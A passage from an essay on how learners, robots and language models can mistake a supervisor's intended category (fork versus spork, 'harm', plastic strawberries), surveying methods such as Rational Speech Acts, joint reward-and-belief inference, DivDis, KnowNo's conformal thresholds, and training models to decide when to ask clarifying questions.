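How well this answer holds up depends on how hard a system searches for ways to satisfy its category. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post from the same debate, applies Yudkowsky's plastic strawberry problem to models trained on human text. To predict what people write about trees, such a model learns the procedure people use to recognize them, and a convincing fake can fool that procedure. Telling the model to find what is "actually a tree" leaves open how the model interprets those words.

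One commenter replied that the fallible human category may be good enough if nobody optimizes for it very hard. The post's author found this plausible but said the argument was about systems far more capable than people. A robot fetching one object from a drawer will rarely find a fake good enough to fool its supervisor. A machine that designs millions of objects and keeps the ones people most readily call trees would be much more likely to produce one.

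So far, there is strong evidence that machines can learn value-laden human categories to some extent, and moderately good evidence that training can make models act on them in ordinary situations. None of the studies above tested a system that searched hard for things at the edge of a category, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

### From forks to harm

"Fork" is a fair stand-in for "harm" in some ways. In both cases, a confound can make two meanings fit the examples equally well, and the supervisor may not notice until conditions change. But a fork is a physical object with a stable shape, the sort of thing Wentworth expects many learners to recognize. People also agree about nearly all forks, and the supervisor can see at once when the robot has brought something else.

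Even if a robot never mistakes a spoon for a fork, that is little evidence that it would recognize harm, because harm has no characteristic shape. Taking away someone's fork after dinner is harmless, but it may not be if that is the only fork they can grip. People disagree about whether offending someone harms them, and some harms take years to appear. New technology also raises cases that nobody considered when labeling the training examples, as life support did.

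A system that misidentifies forks will not necessarily misidentify harm. A robot may bring a spoon instead of a fork because its camera cannot resolve the tines, which has nothing to do with ethics. Parts of "harm" may even be easier for a language model to learn than "fork", because people write a great deal about who harmed whom and very little about what separates a fork from a spork.

Of the studies above, Rane and colleagues' comes closest to testing "harm" directly, because it tests which objects count as weapons. *The Grounding Gap* is also relevant, because harm is abstract and the models seldom mentioned feelings, which people often consider when they judge whether someone has come to harm. Its rating experiment included morality as one of the 14 scales, but that scale covers only how words relate to morality. A model could get every rating right and still misjudge whether an action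 would hurt someone.

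## How a learner can settle which meaning was intended

Even a robot with the wrong category can bring the right object if it considers why its supervisor chose her words. Suppose the table holds a fork and a spork. The kitchen robot's category for "fork" includes both, but the robot has also learned the word "spork", which applies only to the spork. If the supervisor had wanted the spork, she would probably have used the more exact word, so "bring the fork" is evidence that she wants the fork.

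### Why she said "fork"

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into a calculation. It starts with a literal listener, who considers every object that a word fits equally likely:

L₀(o | w) = 1/|w|

Here |w| is the number of candidate objects that the word w fits. The probability is zero for any object o that w doesn't fit. The model then adds a speaker, who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the object she wants:

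S(w | o) ∝ L₀(o | w)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the values still need rescaling so that they add up to 1, and α is the strength of the speaker's preference for informative words. A more careful listener then works backward from the word to the object, using a prior probability P(o) for each object:

L₁(o | w) ∝ S(w | o) P(o)

To the robot, "fork" fits two objects, so L₀ is 1/2 for each. "Spork" fits only one, so L₀ is 1. With α = 1, a speaker who wants the spork says "fork" with probability 1/3 and "spork" with probability 2/3, while a speaker who wants the fork can only say "fork". If the two objects have equal priors, a robot that hears "fork" assigns probability 0.75 to the speaker wanting the fork. With α = 4, that probability rises to 0.94.

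The calculation also works when the fork is in the dishwasher, but only if the robot considers that she might want something that isn't on the table. If it considers only the objects in front of it, the spork is the only candidate and gets a probability of 1. The robot must also know the word "spork" and assume that she does. Otherwise, as far as it can tell, she had no better word for the spork, and the probabilities stay at one half each.

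The size principle rests on similar reasoning about how a teacher picks examples. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) describes an attempt to go further and treat every training example as the act of someone trying to point at something. If a person shows an AI real strawberries and never plastic ones, her choice is evidence against a category that includes plastic ones, even if a good plastic strawberry would fool her.

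Steiner came to think that this doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to identify who is pointing. It might treat the whole process that produces the examples, including the person's mistakes, as the "speaker", and so still learn "whatever she takes for a strawberry". Telling the learner that the speaker is the person is another act of pointing, which it could misinterpret in the same way.

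### What she wants and what she knows

People's actions are evidence too. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and estimates the reward R, a set of numbers that represents what the person wants. The observer normally assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop this assumption and have the observer estimate the person's own picture of the task as well:

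P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the observed behavior, T is what each action actually leads to, and T̃ is what the person believes it leads to. The likelihood P(ζ | R, T̃) is the probability that someone who wants R and plans according to T̃ would act as the person did.

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard whose only entrance is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building concludes that she prefers fast food.

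Suppose instead that the observer starts with four equally likely cases and assumes that Alice always goes to her favorite place if she thinks she can reach it. Later, the observer sees her choose a bakery over a fast food restaurant when both are on an open street.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the building | After the trip to the restaurant | After the trip to the open bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
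| Bakery | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Bakery | No | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fast food | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fast food | No | 1/3 | 0 |

One trip to the restaurant leaves three cases open, and the second trip settles both what she wants and what she knows.

Rane and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles were blocks with "notches", lighter squares that a person could walk through but might overlook. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so it reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. A standard model that estimated only the reward inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The model that also estimated T̃ correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink. The two models did about equally well in the other cases.

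They then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realized the notches were passable. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the standard model's. With only four cases, that difference is weak evidence. The instructions had also told people that a walker might overlook the notches, so the study shows that people can use this explanation, but not that they would think of it themselves.

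The paper also gives an upper limit on how much the learner can lose on the true task by ignoring the person's picture of it:

loss ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖

The last factor measures the largest difference between the real consequences of an action and the ones the person expects, and |R|max is the largest possible reward or penalty for one action. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as later rewards are given more weight. Actual losses could be much smaller than the limit.

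The kitchen robot could treat its supervisor's category as an unknown in the same way. If she pushes the spork away, either she has changed her mind about wanting a fork or her "fork" excludes sporks, and her next few orders would help the robot tell which. But Rane and colleagues gave the maze model only two pictures of the task to choose between, both written by hand. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

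### When a question is worth asking

A robot that is still unsure can ask. Suppose that bringing the wrong object costs 10, in whatever units the supervisor likes, and that interrupting her with a question costs 2. If the robot's confidence in its best guess is p, acting on it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Asking costs 2 if her answer settles the matter. The robot should therefore ask when

10(1 − p) > 2

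or in other words when p is below 0.8. In the example with the spork, p was 0.75, so the robot should ask. If a mistake could start a fire and cost 1,000, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.998. If the supervisor's answers are wrong one time in twenty, asking costs 2.5 on average and the threshold falls to 0.75. This approach is not new: Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trace it to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000.

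The rule fails when the intended meaning is not on the robot's list. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to "fork" meaning "handle with prongs" and 0.1 to it meaning "whatever is left of the bowl". It doesn't ask, because 0.9 is above the threshold. But the supervisor means a utensil for spearing food. Both of the robot's meanings are wrong, and their probabilities add up to 1 only because it considered no others.

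The learner could set aside a probability of 0.2 for "something I haven't thought of". Its confidence in "handle with prongs" would then be 0.72, and it would ask. But the list doesn't show how much to set aside. The wording of the question matters too, since "Do you mean the one with prongs or the one on the left?" has no correct answer.

### The tank story

In a well-known story about this kind of failure, the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did well on the researchers' pictures but failed on new ones. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

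This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which contradict each other about what the network learned. In some versions, it learned to recognize the time of day or how someone developed the film. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research whose data did not have this flaw. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a "legend".

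A documented case comes from chest X-rays. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain and do worse on untreated patients.

The tank story still illustrates which labels a learner would need to request. Many methods for choosing examples to label assume that the learner has roughly the right idea and only needs to find its exact boundary. A network that had learned "cloudy" would then request labels for pictures of medium brightness. If these showed only trees, the supervisor would label them all "no tank", and the network would only learn a more precise brightness threshold. It needs to detect that "cloudy" and "contains a tank" both fit its examples. It could then request a label for a picture of a tank in sunshine, where the two ideas give different answers.

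The kitchen robot has the same choice. If it has learned "the object on the left", it could show its supervisor spoons closer and closer to the middle of the table, or put a fork on the right and ask about that.

There are also far too many rival ideas to ask about them all. The robot could spend weeks asking about the tablecloth and the ceiling lamp before it asked about the tines. The order of its questions depends on its prior, and a prior that badly misjudged which meanings were plausible would put the important question near the end.

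### Classifiers that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a method for finding such rival ideas, called DivDis. It trains one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads must fit the labeled examples. The method also uses unlabeled examples from the conditions in which the system will work, and there it pushes the heads to disagree. Training reduces the sum

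E + λ₁I + λ₂B

where E is the heads' error on the labeled examples, I measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's on the unlabeled ones, and B discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

The training aims to bring I to zero, so that knowing one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. Making the heads give opposite answers would not work, because both could still rely on the same feature. Suppose the unlabeled pictures show equal numbers of forks and spoons, and each utensil is on the left in half of its pictures. If one head labels a picture "fork" when it detects tines and the other does so when it detects no tines, their answers are always opposite, but both rely on the tines. If the second head detects the left side instead, the two heads agree on exactly half of the pictures, and I is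 zero.

The supervisor then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. If one head relies on tines and the other on position, one labeled picture of a fork on the right is enough to choose between them. People can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. In one experiment, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle during training. A map of the areas each head relied on showed that one used the digit and the other used the photograph.

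Lee and colleagues also trained a network on pictures in which waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds always against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network was least accurate. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two separately trained networks reached 36.0% when the researchers used the same labels to choose between them, probably because both had learned the background. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128. But on photographs of faces, it reached 55.0% for the hardest group, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it with labels for each group.

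The unlabeled pictures must include some in which the fork is not on the left. Otherwise, "tines" and "left" give the same answers, and nothing makes the heads learn different rules. Pagliardini and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2022 that trains the classifiers one after another. In 2024, Benoit and colleagues found that both methods were highly sensitive to the mix of unlabeled examples, the choice of network, and the network's earlier training.

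### A threshold with a guarantee

DivDis chooses between meanings before the system goes into use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) deals with single orders as they arrive. In its example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option by the probability that it would choose that option's letter in a multiple-choice test.

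Language models' scores are often overconfident, so KnowNo uses a method called conformal prediction to set a threshold instead of treating the scores as real probabilities. The developers collect practice orders for which they know the right option, record the model's score for that option in each order, and choose a threshold that most of these scores reach. For a new order, KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

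Suppose the supervisor collects 19 practice orders and wants the robot to be right 90% of the time. She lists the right option's score for each order and takes the second lowest, say 0.15, as the threshold. If "bring the fork" scores 0.55 on a new order, "bring the spork" scores 0.30 and every other option scores less than 0.15, the robot keeps two options and asks which one she meant. If the fork scores 0.90, the robot keeps only that option and brings the fork.

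The guarantee follows from counting. The new order adds a twentieth score for a right option. If the new order comes from the same source as the practice orders, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The robot loses the right option only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the robot keeps the right option and either carries it out or lets the supervisor pick it.

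This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. They used 400 practice orders and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets of 400 orders.

| Robot task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked at least once | Right plan without asking for help |
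|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 41% |

The robot met both planning targets, but it asked a great many questions. In the kitchen, some plans did not lead to completed tasks because the robot failed to carry them out, and the guarantee does not cover execution.

The guarantee's most important assumption is that new orders come from the same source as the practice ones. The kitchen supervisor's practice orders all came from tables with a fork, so the guarantee would not apply on the evening when the fork is in the dishwasher. Even with a fair sample, the guarantee covers only the average over all orders. If 5% of orders involved a spork, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still be right 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects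 correctly and that people answer truthfully.

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", partly deals with meanings missing from the list. If the right step is often missing in the practice orders, calibration lowers the threshold until the robot keeps this option often enough. This too works only if the right step is missing about as often in new orders as in the practice orders.

### Harder kitchens

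The kitchen orders in AmbiK were a harder test. Ivanova and colleagues tried KnowNo, two later methods that also use conformal prediction, and a simple method called Binary, in which the model proposes one step and labels it "certain" or "uncertain". They used 100 orders for calibration and 800 for testing, with four older language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B.

All the methods did poorly. They usually asked about almost every order or almost none, whether or not the order was ambiguous. All scored below 20% on matching the options they kept to the objects a person would hesitate between. The GPT models often gave their first choice such a high score that no other option remained. In most cases, Binary covered the intended action more often than the conformal methods did, even though it has no guarantee.

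For each pair of orders, the researchers also checked whether a method kept more options for the ambiguous version than for the complete one. According to their table, the best combination did so 44% of the time, although they write that most methods were below 10%. They think KnowNo did better in its original tests because those orders were short and similar to each other. When they repeated one of those tests with GPT-3.5, the robot succeeded 79% of the time and asked for help 80% of the time, close to the original results.

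AmbiK describes its kitchens only in text. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents that answer questions about their surroundings generally did not recognize when a question was ambiguous. Larger models, better prompts and fine-tuning brought only superficial gains, because the agents relied on the wording of the question rather than what the camera showed.

### Training models to ask

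Ordinary training gives language models little reason to ask clarifying questions. A person who rates a single reply compares an answer that looks finished with a question whose benefit appears only after the user responds. Several methods therefore continue the conversation before scoring the question. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one in which simulated users answer each candidate question, and training favors the questions that lead to the most accurate final answers.

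Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. A correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. A wrong choice is 2 points worse than a correct one, so a question that would identify the item with certainty is worth asking whenever the assistant's confidence in its best guess is below 0.95. In 69% of the test conversations, no question was necessary.

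Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. So it was about twice as likely to ask when the customer had been clear as when the customer had been ambiguous. To see the effect of these error rates in the kitchen, suppose the robot gets 70 clear orders and 30 that fit two objects equally well. The penalty is 10 for a mistake and 2 for a question, as before. Suppose also that the robot always carries out clear orders correctly and that a question always settles an ambiguous one.

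| When the robot asks | Questions | Wrong objects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 15 | 150 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Only when the order is ambiguous | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| At the same rates as the untrained model | 44 | 11 | 199 |

With these penalties, a robot that asked questions as poorly as the untrained model would do worse than one that never asked. Getting models to ask more often is not enough if they ask at the wrong times.

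Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that imitating a perfect questioner doesn't fully solve this, because such training counts a needless question and a wrong answer as equal mistakes. Their method, BACE, leaves the language model unchanged and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A small added component, trained on the points earned, chooses between them. It also receives a list of the items the customer's replies have not ruled out. BACE asked the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement learning methods, which train a single model both to decide and to write.

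*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also found that knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are different skills. It gave a model one reward for questions whose answers helped and another for asking when a query was ambiguous. With only the first reward, the model asked useful questions but too few of them, while with only the second it asked more often but less productively. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 0.795 on PACIFIC, a test based on financial documents. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.

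*SpeakRL* (2025) reports larger gains from using reinforcement learning to teach a model when and what to ask. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the base model's and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4, which has since had several successors. Its conversations also became shorter. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a similar approach for robots. If someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs, the robot keeps asking questions until it has a complete instruction, then moves its arm.

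These results come mostly from small models and cooperative users. In the shopping study, the user was a program that answered every question correctly from a database. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also used a simulated user, and people had to mark which queries were ambiguous before the model could be trained. The paper warns that the model inherits those people's judgments and may work less well for users who phrase things differently.

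### Questions with obvious answers

Even a well-chosen question takes someone's time. In *Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017) argue that because instructors have limited patience, an agent that learns from a person must get as much as it can from each exchange and should avoid questions with obvious answers. People ask for clarification fairly rarely. According to a study that Ivanova and colleagues cite, clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. KnowNo asked in most of its trials, although its designers had chosen many of the orders to be ambiguous.

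A robot can sometimes avoid asking a question by looking again. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes cases where the robot hasn't seen enough from cases where the supervisor's meaning is unclear. If the camera is too far away to show a fork's tines, the robot should move closer. But if it can clearly see two forks, looking again won't reveal which one the supervisor wants.

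### Questions the supervisor cannot answer

The question that would be most informative if answered correctly may be a poor choice if people often get it wrong. Researchers often measure how informative a question is by its information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty, in bits. Suppose the supervisor wants one of eight utensils, all equally likely. Four of them belonged to her grandmother, and two of the eight have red handles. If she answers correctly, asking whether the utensil was her grandmother's yields 1 bit, and asking whether the handle is red yields 0.81. But if she gets the question about her grandmother wrong a quarter of the time, it yields only 0.19 bits, less than a quarter of what the question about the handle yields.

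In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) designed a robot that chooses its questions both for how well they separate the objects and for how easily people can answer them. They reason that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, which lead to more questions.

This helps only if the distinction exists in the supervisor's own categories. Steiner notes that a few gestures and some broken Latin could tell an ancient Roman which animals you mean by "horse", but that explaining potassium-40 would take a long course of lessons. A learner whose ontology differs from its supervisor's could be in the same position as someone explaining potassium-40 to a Roman. It might clearly understand how its two candidate meanings differ but have no short description of the difference that its supervisor would understand.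 It could still show her examples, but she might not notice what distinguishes them.

### Answers in the wrong category

The kitchen robot can ask a question and still not correct its mistake. Suppose only the spork is on the table, and the robot asks, "Do you want the fork?" The supervisor says yes, and the robot brings the spork. She would have said yes whether "fork" meant a utensil for spearing food or a handle with prongs, so the robot can't learn from her answer which meaning was right. It may even become more confident, because it counts her "yes" as confirmation.

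KnowNo has the same weakness. If the robot's vision system labels the spork "fork", the supervisor might have to choose between "bring the fork" and "bring the spoon". She truthfully picks the fork, and the robot brings her the spork. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the text describes the objects correctly.

The robot would do better to hold up the spork and ask, "Is this what you want?" Her answer is then about the object and doesn't depend on what either of them means by "fork". If she says no, that counts against the meaning "handle with prongs", but she might be objecting to the short prongs or to the spoon-like bowl. The robot could separate these two reasons by showing her a fork with unusually short prongs. She may also refuse the spork because she isn't hungry anymore, so the robot should ask whether it counts as a fork as well as whether she wants it.

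Asking what counts as a fork can be worthwhile even when the robot is fairly confident, because the answer also helps with later orders, while asking which of two forks she wants helps only once. If the robot expects five more evenings with a spork and no fork, the total penalty for a wrong category could be 50 instead of 10. A question with a penalty of 2 is then worth asking whenever the robot's confidence is below 0.96.
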